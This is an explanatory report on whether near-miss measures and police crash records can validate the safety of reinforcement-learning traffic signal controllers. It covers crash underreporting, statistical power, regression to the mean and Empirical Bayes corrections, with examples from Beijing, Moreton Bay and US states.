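# Whether surrogate safety measures such as time-to-collision can validate AI-controlled traffic signals when police-reported crash data are incomplete

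## How learned signal controllers work and what it means to validate their safety

Traffic signals stop streams of vehicles and pedestrians from crossing the same patch of road at the same time. The signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, decides which streams get a green light and for how long. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rules for that decision. A learned signal controller instead gets its timing policy from machine learning, usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well.

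Learned controllers often cause less delay than older ones, at least in simulation. Their safety is harder to establish, because crashes at any one junction are rare and police records omit about half of them. Many evaluators therefore count near misses instead of crashes, such as two vehicles coming within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Whether near misses can support a conclusion about safety depends on how the controller changes traffic and on exactly what is being concluded.

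### Phases, clearance times and types of control

Engineers group movements that can safely run together, such as the two opposing through streams on a main road, into phases. Under the definition used by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), a phase consists of the right-of-way, the yellow change interval and the red clearance interval. During red clearance, often loosely called "all-red", the old phase is red and the next is not yet green, so late vehicles can leave the junction.

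FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a 2008 guide that a second edition has since replaced, gives a standard way to calculate both intervals:

yellow = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

red clearance = (junction width + vehicle length) / speed

A level approach at 30 mph to a junction 70 feet wide needs about 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of red clearance, assuming a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 10 feet per second squared and a 20-foot vehicle.

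Each phase also has a minimum green, which FHWA says gives a stopped driver time to get moving and partly cross before the yellow appears. Typical minimums are 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn and 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast major road. Pedestrians usually get at least 7 seconds of walk signal, followed by a clearance time long enough to finish crossing. At 3.5 feet per second, a 60-foot road needs 17 seconds of clearance.

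Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan, which may vary by time of day. Actuated control uses vehicle detectors and fixed rules to decide when to end a green. After the minimum green has passed, each new vehicle extends the green slightly, until a long enough gap appears or the green reaches its maximum. Adaptive control keeps recalculating the timings from observed or predicted traffic. The best-known adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS, date from the late twentieth century and do not use reinforcement learning. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, reports that they improve travel times by up to 10–20% when engineers calibrate them properly.

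### One decision, step by step

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a simulated four-armed junction with the eight-phase layout that real US controllers use. Their design is a good example because it meets most of the constraints on a field controller.

At each decision point, the controller receives the state, which lists the number of vehicles in every approach lane and the seconds of green each active phase has had. It then picks an action, here one of eight pairs of compatible phases to run next. Some pairs are not allowed at a given moment, for instance because the current green has not reached its minimum, so the software reduces their probability to practically zero before the controller chooses. The chosen pair runs until the next time a change is possible.

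The controller then receives a reward, the number it is trained to maximise. Kwesiga and colleagues add up the delay of every vehicle on the approaches, divide by 300 seconds and negate the result. Twenty vehicles with 30 seconds of delay each would give a reward of −2. The simulator also supplies the next state, with updated lane counts and elapsed green times, and the loop repeats.

A second neural network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from any state, because a controller trained only on immediate reward would clear one queue and ignore the one building up behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic values the old state at −40 and the new one at −37. With an immediate reward of −2 and the study's discount factor of 0.99, the decision scores −2 + 0.99 × (−37) + 40 = 1.37. A positive score means the decision turned out better than the critic's estimate, so training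 makes the same choice somewhat more likely in similar states. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller this way for 5,000 simulated hours.

On a traffic pattern from its training, the controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated controller. A version trained on only one pattern did worse than actuated control on the busy eastbound approach once the pattern changed a lot. A version trained on three patterns handled the change much better. Because a learned policy can behave quite differently under unfamiliar demand, near misses recorded in a quiet month may be a poor guide to safety on a festival weekend.

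This reward has no term for crashes or near misses. If the controller can save a second of delay by ending a green just as a fast group of cars arrives, it receives a higher reward for doing so. Some researchers add safety terms to the reward.

Alsaqabi's controller, which also exists only in simulation, instead sets the length of each green. *Traffic-R1* (2025) replaces the small neural network with a 3-billion-parameter language model trained in a simulated traffic environment. *The Real Deal*, a 2022 review by Chen, Fang and Sadeh, cites a count in which 62% of studies let the controller choose the next phase and its duration, while 32% had it adjust a repeating cycle.

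### What the controller can change, and what stops it

Depending on its design, a learned controller can change the order of phases, the length of each green and how often the signal switches. It normally can't shorten the yellow or skip red clearance, because engineers fix those values outside the learned part of the controller.

Separate hardware guards against green lights for two conflicting streams of traffic. Signal cabinets contain a conflict monitor, also listed under names such as "malfunction management unit" in the Washington State transport department's *Test Method T 423* (2024). If the monitor detects a potential conflict, it switches the whole junction to flashing lights. The flashing continues until a technician fixes the fault, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red in every direction.

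So a bad policy shouldn't be able to produce conflicting greens, however it was trained. But the monitor doesn't check whether a permitted change comes at a bad moment. A controller can meet every minimum and never trip the monitor, yet still switch more often than the controller it replaced, or switch when more drivers are too close to stop comfortably. A safety evaluation has to look for these risks.

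### How signal timing contributes to crashes

Rear-end crashes are the most obvious candidate. They can happen when one driver brakes for a yellow and the driver behind expects to keep going. Shortening a signal's cycle from 90 to 60 seconds raises the number of yellows on an approach from 40 to 60 an hour. The FHWA manual also warns that a minimum green shorter than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes.

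Right-angle crashes happen when a vehicle enters the intersection late or runs the red and collides with cross traffic that has just started moving. Yellow and red clearance intervals exist largely to prevent these crashes. The manual cites studies in which right-angle crashes fell significantly after red clearance was introduced, but also a Minnesota study in which crash rates fell for only about a year. A one-year evaluation there would have missed that the benefit was temporary.

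Left-turn crashes depend heavily on whether turning drivers get a protected phase or must pick a gap in oncoming traffic. Every left turn in the simulation by Kwesiga and colleagues had a protected phase, so their results can't show how a learned controller affects the way drivers choose gaps.

Pedestrians face a similar problem where vehicles turn across a crosswalk during the walk signal. Some agencies let pedestrians start a few seconds before the turning traffic. Research on learned controllers has mostly ignored pedestrians. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers, only one of which accounted for them.

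Reducing one of these risks can also increase another. Switching the signal less often means fewer yellows but longer reds, and some researchers penalise long reds because they believe frustrated drivers take chances. A controller could reduce rear-end crashes but increase pedestrian injuries, which a single total would not show.

### What cities actually run

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning signal controller in use on real roads. Cities now advertise "AI traffic lights" fairly often, but the label covers several different things.

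In Beijing's Chaoyang district, software agents have run signals at 62 junctions since June 2026. One agent looks for congestion and its causes, another generates a timing plan, and a third sends the plan to the signals. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) ("AI traffic police" start work at 62 Chaoyang junctions) reported that delay fell by an average of more than 15% at major junctions and that stops along main roads fell by 25.2%. The article gave no crash or near-miss figures. It also didn't explain how the agents got their timing policy, so there is little basis for counting Chaoyang as a field test of reinforcement learning.

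The City of Moreton Bay, in Queensland, announced a much smaller pilot in July 2026, at one junction in Petrie, with installation due later in the year. The new system controls individual movements instead of following a preset sequence of phases. According to the City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), the council is also shortening the all-red time "while maintaining safe margins". If right-angle near misses rise after the switch, the cause could be the control policy or the shorter all-red time, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two.

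Other projects use AI only to monitor traffic. In Logan, also in Queensland, AI analysed camera footage from four junctions to find near misses. MAIC, the state's motor accident insurance regulator, describes the output as material for the council's own road safety decisions. *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, describes a plan to have AI count waiting pedestrians and lengthen their walk signal to match. There the AI supplies the count, and a fairly simple rule could set the signal length from it. A system that proposes timings for an engineer to approve is a separate case, because a person still makes the decision.

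A traffic signal system can choose its own timings without having learned how. The press often presents Pittsburgh's Surtrac as an AI success, and Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, credits its pilot with 25% shorter travel times. Chen and colleagues, however, treat Surtrac as a non-learning system that works by scheduling. We can therefore infer little from its record about the safety of a policy learned through trial and error in a simulator.

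### Three claims an evaluator might make

Validating a controller means showing that evidence supports a stated safety claim about it. The claim "the new signals are safe" is too vague to validate, but it can be made more precise in at least three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

Let R be the injury-crash rate under the new controller divided by the rate the old one would have produced in the same traffic. The new controller is safer if R is below 1. A weaker claim, which medical statisticians call non-inferiority, is that the new controller is no worse by more than a stated margin, for example that R is below 1.10. A third claim sets a limit for the new controller alone, such as fewer than one injury crash every two years at a given junction.

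Suppose a study estimates R at 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.08. The interval stays below 1.10, so the study has shown that the new controller is no more than 10% worse, but the interval includes 1, so the study has not shown that the controller is safer. If the interval ran from 0.6 to 1.5, the study would support neither claim, though someone might carelessly report "no significant difference in safety". The 10% margin is a policy choice that someone should make before seeing the data. In a network with 200 injury crashes a year, it would allow up to 20 more.

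Both comparative claims depend on the choice of old controller. Alsaqabi's simulated controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control but by 34% compared with actuated control, and a safety comparison could shift in the same way. However, comparisons are less sensitive to some data errors than absolute rates are. If police record half of all injury crashes under both controllers, R is unaffected, but the absolute crash rate would look half as high as it really is.

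Crash records are the most direct evidence for any of these claims. A police report typically gives the place, time, type and severity of a crash, and an analyst counts the crashes at a junction before and after a change. Chen and colleagues point out that this method is reactive, because crashes must happen before it can measure safety, and that severity and environmental conditions can bias which crashes are reported. Property-damage-only crashes are especially easy to miss.

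A surrogate safety measure is a quantity measured in ordinary traffic and used in place of crash counts. Analysts usually count traffic conflicts, which are events in which two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds left until that collision, and post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. An event counts as a conflict when the measure falls below a chosen threshold. A cruder surrogate is the number of people who step out on the flashing red signal. At a busy crossing in Manly, Sydney, a trial of AI cameras and adaptive lights reduced that number by 34%, and NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* presented this as a cut in risk of more than 30%. That is right only if injuries fall in proportion to the number of people stepping out, which the 34% figure alone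 can't show.

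## What police crash records leave out

A crash can help evaluate a signal controller only if it is in the police database, at the right junction and with roughly the right severity, and many crashes don't meet these conditions. This would matter less if the missing crashes were a constant share of the total, but a new controller, or a new police policy in the same year, can change which crashes go missing.

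### From impact to database

Some crashes are missing from police records because police never hear of them. The National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026) gives common reasons for this. The drivers may settle privately because of insurance, the crash may involve only one vehicle, or nobody may look hurt at the time.

A call to the emergency services doesn't guarantee a police report either. Calma and Jackson (2021), in *Observed disparities between 911 calls and crash reports*, describe a policy in Washington, D.C., under which police write no report without a cooperating victim. A crash may therefore go unrecorded if the cyclist gets up and rides away. Other forces, such as the US Park Police, also handle some of the city's crashes, and the city police then have no reason to file a report.

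Most US states also set a minimum amount of damage for reporting a property-damage-only crash, in which nobody is injured. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania's test is whether a vehicle needed towing. The same damage can therefore lead to a crash record in one state but not in another. States also revise their thresholds, and between revisions rising repair costs push more crashes over a fixed dollar amount.

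Even when police report a crash, they can record its location incorrectly or leave out the coordinates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that California's police data often lacked coordinates, so they had to match crashes to areas by city and region name. That is adequate for studying a whole urban area, but in a study of one junction, a crash recorded 200 metres away can be attributed to the wrong signal. Police records can also misstate whether a crash was related to an intersection. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, cite work on misclassified intersection crashes in Iowa, where combining officers' written narratives with the coded fields cut error rates by 54%.

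Injury codes are rough too. Police officers judge severity without medical training, sometimes after the ambulance has left. According to Blincoe and colleagues, about 26% of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom police coded as uninjured were injured, and about 32% of those coded in the most severe non-fatal category had only a minor injury. Both figures come from 1980s data, which the team kept because the newer medical database doesn't cover people outside vehicles.

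### How many crashes are missing

The standard US estimates come from the same report, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published. They cover crashes in 2019.

| Type of crash | In police records | Not in police records | Share missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% |
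| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |
| All crashes | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 53.2% |

Among injured people, the share missing from police records also falls with severity, from about 34% for minor injuries to 27% for moderate ones and 6% for serious ones. The zero for fatal crashes comes from a separate federal census of road deaths.

The method is not precise enough to justify the decimals in the estimates. They rest largely on a telephone survey from late 2009 and the first half of 2010, described in NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015). The survey collected data on 2,299 crashes, of which 697 had not been reported to police. After weighting, unreported crashes made up about 30% of the total. In a similar survey in 1981, the figure was 47%.

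Raising the figure from 30% to 53.2% required other evidence. A driver who phoned the police will answer yes to the survey question even if no officer filed a report. Insurance records also contained significantly more damaged vehicles than either the survey or the police data implied, and Blincoe and colleagues treated those records as the more accurate count of what people report to insurers.

For injuries, the main problem was that the survey asked in detail only about the person on the phone. The team added injuries from the answers about other people in the vehicle, which raised the number of injured occupants by a factor of 1.51. They used that factor to raise the unreported rate, assuming that the other occupants' injuries were about as severe as the respondents'. The 31.9% figure therefore depends on a sizeable adjustment as well as an old survey.

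No newer national figure seems to have replaced these. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* still cites the report as the US Department of Transportation's latest estimate of crash costs. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) puts police-reported crashes in 2023 at about 6.1 million. If the share of crashes reported to police was the same as in 2019, the total would be around 13 million, but nobody can be confident that it was.

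National averages also hide differences between road users. Calma and Jackson matched emergency calls from six weeks in spring 2021 to the police crash file in Washington, D.C. Of 2,566 crashes involving only vehicles, 259 (10%) had an emergency call but no police report. Of 236 crashes in which a vehicle hit someone outside it, usually a pedestrian or cyclist, 71 (30%) had a call but no report. In at least 21 of those 71, the injured person refused medical care or left the scene.

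A call and a report counted as the same crash if they had the same date and type and were within 500 metres of each other, a distance that can span several city junctions. Some pairs were probably different crashes, which would make the 30% too low. Crashes that another police force handled would make it too high, although Calma and Jackson judged from a map that these weren't the main cause of the missing matches. The comparison also leaves out crashes that appeared on neither list. The data cover six weeks in one city, so they can't give a national rate. The National Academies' review also cites studies in which motorcyclists and cyclists had the lowest reporting rates of any road users.

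### When missing crashes bias a comparison

The reporting rate is the share of crashes that end up in police records. The recorded number of crashes is the true number multiplied by that rate, so for a before-and-after comparison:

recorded after / recorded before = (true after / true before) × (reporting rate after / reporting rate before)

A constant reporting rate cancels out of a ratio of crash counts, however low the rate is. But a low rate makes the ratio less precise, because random variation is proportionally larger in smaller counts. It is roughly 14% for a count of 50, compared with 10% for a count of 100.

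A change in the reporting rate does not cancel out of the ratio of recorded crashes after installation to those before. If the rate falls from 50% to 45%, a controller that causes 10% more crashes will have a recorded ratio of 1.10 × 0.9 = 0.99 and appear to have almost no effect. More years of data under the same two reporting rates would only make this wrong result look more certain.

In March 2019 the New York police stopped responding to minor damage-only crashes on Staten Island. Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Will No Longer Respond to Minor Car Crashes* compared the years before and after the change and found that recorded non-injury crashes fell 62%, from 9,571 to 3,640. The outlet thought the real number had probably stayed about the same. If so, the reporting rate had dropped to 38% of its old level, and a learned controller introduced across the borough that spring would have seemed to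 cause that drop in crashes.

North Dakota made a similar change in 2013, when it narrowed its reporting requirement to injury and fatal crashes. Recorded collisions with wildlife fell from 3,488 a year to 133. Bello and colleagues describe the harm as a much smaller sample rather than bias, because the study they cite was looking for seasonal patterns, which had become too faint to detect. A comparison of crash counts from before and after 2013 would be severely biased by the change in reporting.

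Even national totals can shift with changes in how data are collected. When NHTSA replaced its crash sampling system in 2016, the estimated number of injuries rose because the new system counted them better.

A signal controller can change the overall reporting rate, even if police policy stays the same, by changing the kinds of crashes that happen. Suppose there are 100 crashes before the controller is installed, 50 with injuries and 50 with damage only. At the 2019 national rates, police record 68.1% of the injury crashes and 40.3% of the damage-only crashes, or about 34 + 20 = 54. Suppose there are also 100 crashes afterward, but 25 cause injuries and 75 cause only damage. Police then record about 17 + 30 = 47. The recorded total has fallen by about 13%, although the true total is the same.

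In this case the controller did some good, since injury crashes halved. A reader of the police total would correctly conclude that safety had improved but would misunderstand why. A shift from vehicle crashes to pedestrian crashes would be worse. Suppose a controller prevents ten vehicle-only crashes and causes ten crashes with pedestrians. At the rates in the Washington comparison, police would record nine fewer vehicle-only crashes and seven more pedestrian crashes. The recorded total would fall by two, even though the harm would almost certainly increase.

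Comparison junctions, where the old controller stays in place, help correct for only some changes in crash reporting. If police stop attending minor crashes across the whole city, the drop appears at both sets of junctions and an analyst can divide it out. But an analyst can't use the comparison junctions to detect a change in the reporting rate that occurs only where the new controller runs, as happens if the controller changes the mix of crashes.

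### Counting only injury crashes

The simplest remedy is to ignore damage-only crashes. In the example above, recorded injury crashes then fall from about 34 to 17, matching the true 50% reduction. But this discards about two-thirds of the records, since only 2.2 million of the 6.6 million police-reported crashes in 2019 involved a non-fatal injury.

Staten Island offers a rough test of whether the new policy affected records of injury crashes, which it was not supposed to do. Recorded injury crashes there fell 12.8%, from 2,074 to 1,809, while the citywide count fell about 5%. Staten Island therefore recorded about 8% fewer injury crashes than if it had followed the citywide trend. For counts of that size, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3%.

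Safety on the island may have improved, or some crashes with slight injuries may have gone unrecorded because the caller described a minor crash and no officer came to check. Data from one borough over two years can't separate these explanations. But 8% is about the size of effect that a controller evaluation has to detect, so an evaluator can't assume that a policy on minor crashes doesn't affect injury counts.

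Nor does a legal duty to report injuries close the gap. Washington's police must file a report whenever a crash injures anyone, and the file still lacked 30% of the crashes with people outside vehicles. (Some of those people may have been unhurt.)

### Adding hospital and insurance records

Hospitals treat people injured in crashes whether or not police record the crash. Analysts can therefore estimate the police reporting rate through record linkage, which matches patients to police reports by name, identity number, date, age or a combination of these. The estimate is the share of patients with a match. The National Academies review describes a 2001 study by Alsop and Langley that linked 63% of selected hospital records to a crash report. In a Malaysian study, the hospital database held 7,625 people from crashes and the police database held 362. The police data included 4.1% of the hospital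 cases.

Linking police reports to patient records is most useful for evaluating a controller when it is done separately for the periods before and after the switch. Suppose police reports exist for 60 of every 100 crash patients before the switch and 54 of every 100 after it. The ratio of reporting rates is 0.9, so a recorded injury ratio of 0.95 becomes 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, which is a slight worsening rather than an improvement.

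That correction assumes that hospital patients represent everyone hurt in a crash, which is doubtful for people who treat a sore neck at home. It also needs good identifiers, and privacy rules often limit access to them. Errors in hospital coding produce false or missed matches. Damage-only crashes don't appear in hospital data.

Insurance claims cover many of those crashes. In the 2009–10 survey, according to Blincoe and colleagues, people had reported 78.8% of damage-only cases to an insurer and 64.2% to the police, and about a fifth of the cases had gone to an insurer but not to the police. But claims are also incomplete, because a driver with a high deductible has little reason to claim for a scraped bumper. The formula above therefore applies to claims exactly as it does to police reports. Teoh and colleagues add that researchers often can't get insurance data, or can get it only for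 a particular period and place.

### Estimating the crashes on neither list

Some crashes appear in no database. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, tries to estimate them from the overlap between two lists:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

In the Washington data, 71 crashes involving people outside vehicles appeared only in the emergency calls, 71 only in the police file and 94 in both. Each list therefore has 165 crashes, and the estimated total is 165 × 165 / 94, or about 290, including about 54 crashes on neither list. This gives an estimated police reporting rate of 57%, compared with 70% when only crashes on at least one list are counted.

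The estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If ten of the unmatched crashes on one list were the same as ten on the other, the overlap would be 104 and the estimate would drop to about 262.

A deeper weakness is the assumption that appearing on one list makes a crash no more likely to appear on the other. The telephone survey allows an unusual check on this because it included cases that people had reported to nobody. Of the damage-only cases, 58.4% had been reported to both police and insurers, 20.4% only to insurers, 5.8% only to police and 15.3% to neither. An analyst with only the two lists would use the formula to estimate that about 2% of cases were on neither. The actual share was more than seven times that, because people who report to either police or insurers tend to report to both.

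The same may be true in Washington, since a serious crash is likely to bring both an ambulance and a police report. If so, 290 is too low. Most of the studies in the National Academies review failed to find an effective way to quantify misreporting for particular types of crash.

Mislabelled crash records are easier to correct than missing ones. Bello and colleagues used 4.9 million crash records from four states to train models to recognise collisions with animals from the other fields in the report. Within a state, the models could estimate the share of such crashes to within 0.001, but the calibration didn't carry over from one state to another. This kind of method also can't recover crashes that police never recorded.

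### Corrections from automated-vehicle studies

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have had to take underreporting seriously because the two sets of records are so different. Until June 2025, US rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any physical contact, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes at all.

One way to correct for unreported crashes is to scale up the human figures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, applies the national 32% underreporting estimate to its human benchmark for injury crashes. Its data through June 2026 show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for the benchmark, or 82% fewer. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be roughly 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The reduction is large either way, but an evaluator trying to detect a 5% change at a set of traffic signals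 would depend much more on the accuracy of the correction. Waymo acknowledges that a confidence interval for the 32% is hard to compute and that the true figure may differ between cities.

A single national correction for under-reporting cancels out in a before-and-after study of signals, so it matters only for claims about the absolute number of crashes. Suppose the limit is 0.5 injury crashes a year, and police have recorded two in five years, or 0.4 a year. The recorded rate is within the limit, but dividing it by the national reporting rate of 68.1% gives 0.59, which is above the limit.

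Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag deployed or someone was seriously injured, without adjusting those figures. Such crashes are less likely to go unreported, though the company notes that no estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes. But they are also far rarer, and a small group of junctions may go years without one.

Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach and cut the driverless records down to what people would have reported. They read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that these included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The team considers the method unsustainable as fleets grow. It also wouldn't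 transfer to signals, because it starts from a nearly complete list of minor crashes, which an evaluator at a junction doesn't have.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a method that is easier to apply elsewhere. Jang defined a police-reportable crash in two ways, one based on injuries, towing or airbag deployment and the other on a written version of the reasonable-person test, and accepted a finding only if it held under both definitions.

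The towing criterion needs care because operators often tow a driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. With all tows included, reversing crashes looked about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle. A criterion that seems objective can therefore depend on what a company or police force does after a crash, and that practice can change during a study.

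An evaluator of traffic signals can use the same bracketing by setting a plausible range for the change in the reporting rate and checking whether the conclusion holds at both ends. Suppose the recorded injury ratio is 0.95, and the change in reporting lies somewhere between zero and the 8% drop that Staten Island's injury figures might reflect. The true ratio then lies between 0.95 and 0.95 / 0.92, or about 1.03. The controller could have done anything from reducing injury crashes by 5% to increasing them by 3%, before any allowance for chance.

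## Why crash counts at a few junctions rarely settle the question

Even if police recorded every crash, an evaluator comparing two controllers at a few junctions would usually have too few crashes to tell which one is safer.

### How much yearly counts vary by chance

Engineers usually model a junction's yearly crash count with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a junction that averages 20 crashes a year has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Its count will fall between 11 and 29 in roughly 95% of years even if nothing about the junction changes. In about 15% of comparisons between two such years, the second year will have at least seven fewer crashes than the first, and a controller installed between them would seem to have cut crashes by around 30% even if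 it had no effect.

Crash counts become more reliable only slowly as years of data are added. In an example from the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), most junctions with the same underlying rate of 20 crashes a year have between 45 and 75 crashes after three years. Junctions that average four a year would need 25 years to reach 100 crashes, when most counts fall within 20% of the mean. Traffic at a junction is unlikely to stay the same for even a few years.

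### How many crashes a comparison needs

Statisticians plan a study around two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that a controller with no effect would produce a "significant" result only 5% of the time. Having 80% power means that a real effect of the stated size would produce one 80% of the time. If R is again the ratio of the new crash rate to the old one, and both periods are equally long, then

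crashes needed before = (1 + 1/R) × (2.80 / ln R)²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The term 1 + 1/R allows for chance variation in both counts. For a 20% reduction, R is 0.8 and ln R is −0.2231, so the study needs about 354 recorded crashes before the switch and 283 after. If each junction records 20 crashes a year before the switch, that takes roughly 18 junction-years on each side, for example six junctions observed for three years before and three years after.

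When crash records are missing, an evaluation needs more data. If a junction has 20 crashes a year and police record 47% of them, the 2019 national average, the evaluator sees only 9.4 a year and needs about 38 junction-years of data both before and after the change. For the same six junctions, that means more than six years of data in each period.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. At 20 recorded crashes per junction a year, detecting a 10% reduction takes about 75 junction-years of data for each controller, and a 5% reduction takes about 306. Showing that a new controller is no more than 10% worse takes about 86, assuming the two controllers are equally safe.

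Many junctions also have fewer than 20 crashes a year. The Federal Highway Administration's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021) gives average recorded crashes for junctions in three states, from which the requirement for a 20% reduction follows:

| State | All crashes per junction-year | Junction-years needed on each side | Injury and fatal crashes per junction-year | Junction-years needed on each side |
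| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 20.4 | 17 | 6.0 | 59 |
| Florida | 15.1 | 23 | 6.7 | 53 |
| Virginia | 6.5 | 54 | 2.2 | 158 |

Counting only injury crashes avoids some of the problems with police records but roughly triples the time needed. Fatal crashes averaged 0.05 per junction-year in Florida and Texas and 0.01 in Virginia. At the higher rate, a study of fatal crashes alone would need about 7,000 junction-years in each group.

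These figures are minimums because weather, roadworks and changes in traffic make real counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. A comparison group adds more chance variation. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), which evaluates a system for monitoring signals, matched each street that had the system with one that didn't. With two groups of equal size, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 33 junction-years per group both before and after the change, instead of 18.

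A large enough deployment can record enough crashes to detect a small change. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that an AI congestion model at 360 junctions raised average speed by 12.9%. If each junction had 20 recorded crashes a year, the city would accumulate 306 junction-years in about ten months, enough in principle to detect a 5% change in crashes. At the same crash rate, a pilot at one junction, like the one in Moreton Bay, would take about 300 years.

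### Regression to the mean

Cities often install new equipment where crash counts have recently been high. Some of those junctions are dangerous, but others have only had a few unlucky years, and their counts will tend to fall whatever the city does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 report illustrates it with 84 junctions that all have the same true rate of four crashes a year, or 12 in three years. By chance, some will have 16 or more. The agency responsible for them hires a consultant, who sprinkles "safety water" on these apparently dangerous junctions. Over the next three years they average 12 crashes again, and the consultant advertises a 33% reduction. (The Poisson model gives a similar figure: junctions with at least 16 crashes average about 17.6, so the drop to 12 is about 32%.)

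A learned controller could get the same undeserved credit. The risk is lower if the city chose the junctions for their congestion, but a run of bad crashes can easily influence that choice too. Waiting for more data doesn't reliably fix the problem, since work by Hauer and Persaud, which the report cites, found that the bias can be significant even with six years of data.

### The Empirical Bayes correction

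The usual remedy is a method called Empirical Bayes. The analyst first takes a group of similar junctions without the new controller and fits a model that predicts crashes from traffic volume and layout. For each treated junction, the analyst then combines the model's prediction with the recorded count:

expected crashes before = w × predicted + (1 − w) × recorded

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

The overdispersion parameter, k, measures how much similar junctions differ in ways the model doesn't explain. If k is large, the prediction is a poor guide to any one junction, so the recorded count gets more weight.

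Suppose the model predicts 12 crashes in the three years before the switch and police recorded 18. With k at 0.13, the value for all crashes in the Florida data, w is 0.39 and the expected number is about 15.7. If police record 12 in the three years after the switch, the reduction is 33% in the simple comparison and 23% in the corrected one. In the safety-water example, every junction has the same true rate, so k is zero, the expected number is 12 and the apparent benefit disappears. A real study also adjusts the expected number for changes in traffic after the switch.

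Empirical Bayes depends on the quality of its prediction model. At 205 rural junctions in California and Michigan, such models explained on average only about 41% of the variation in crash rates. Empirical Bayes also ignores the uncertainty in the model itself, so its confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. Full Bayes estimates everything together and includes that uncertainty in the result. In Florida, the Federal Highway Administration's researchers used both methods on the same right-angle crashes. Empirical Bayes gave a statistically significant 21% increase, with an interval from 3% to 38%. Full Bayes gave a 24% increase, with an interval from a 5% decrease to a 61% increase.

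Neither method can correct for a change in the reporting rate.

### What zero deaths can show

If the expected number of events in a period is m, the Poisson probability of seeing none is e^−m, which is about 5% when m is 3. An evaluator who sees no events can therefore use this "rule of three" to say with 95% confidence that the true average is below 3 for that amount of exposure.

A July 2026 Beijing News Radio headline, *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* ("Beijing's AI model manages traffic lights, no fatal crashes at key junctions in the first half of the year"), seemed to credit AI with preventing deaths. One hundred junctions over half a year make 50 junction-years, so the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 3 / 50, or 0.06 per junction per year. That is above the averages for all three US states. At the Florida and Texas rate, 50 junction-years would pass without a fatal crash about 8%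 of the time, and at the Virginia rate about 61%. The result is therefore compatible with ordinary signals on some American roads, though Beijing's traffic is very different.

The headline also joined two separate facts. Beijing Daily's *北京发布交通综治半年“成绩单”，重点路口非机动车头盔佩戴率达95%* (2026) (on the city's half-year traffic results) lists the absence of deaths under the management of electric bicycles, alongside 95% helmet use at the same 100 junctions. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) ("AI traffic lights go live at 19 Beijing junctions, congestion index down about 19%") reports that in early June the AI system was running at 19 junctions in Haidian district, where it could lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. Even if all 19 had used the system for the whole half-year without a death, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be about 0.32 per junction per year, or roughly one every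 three years at each junction.

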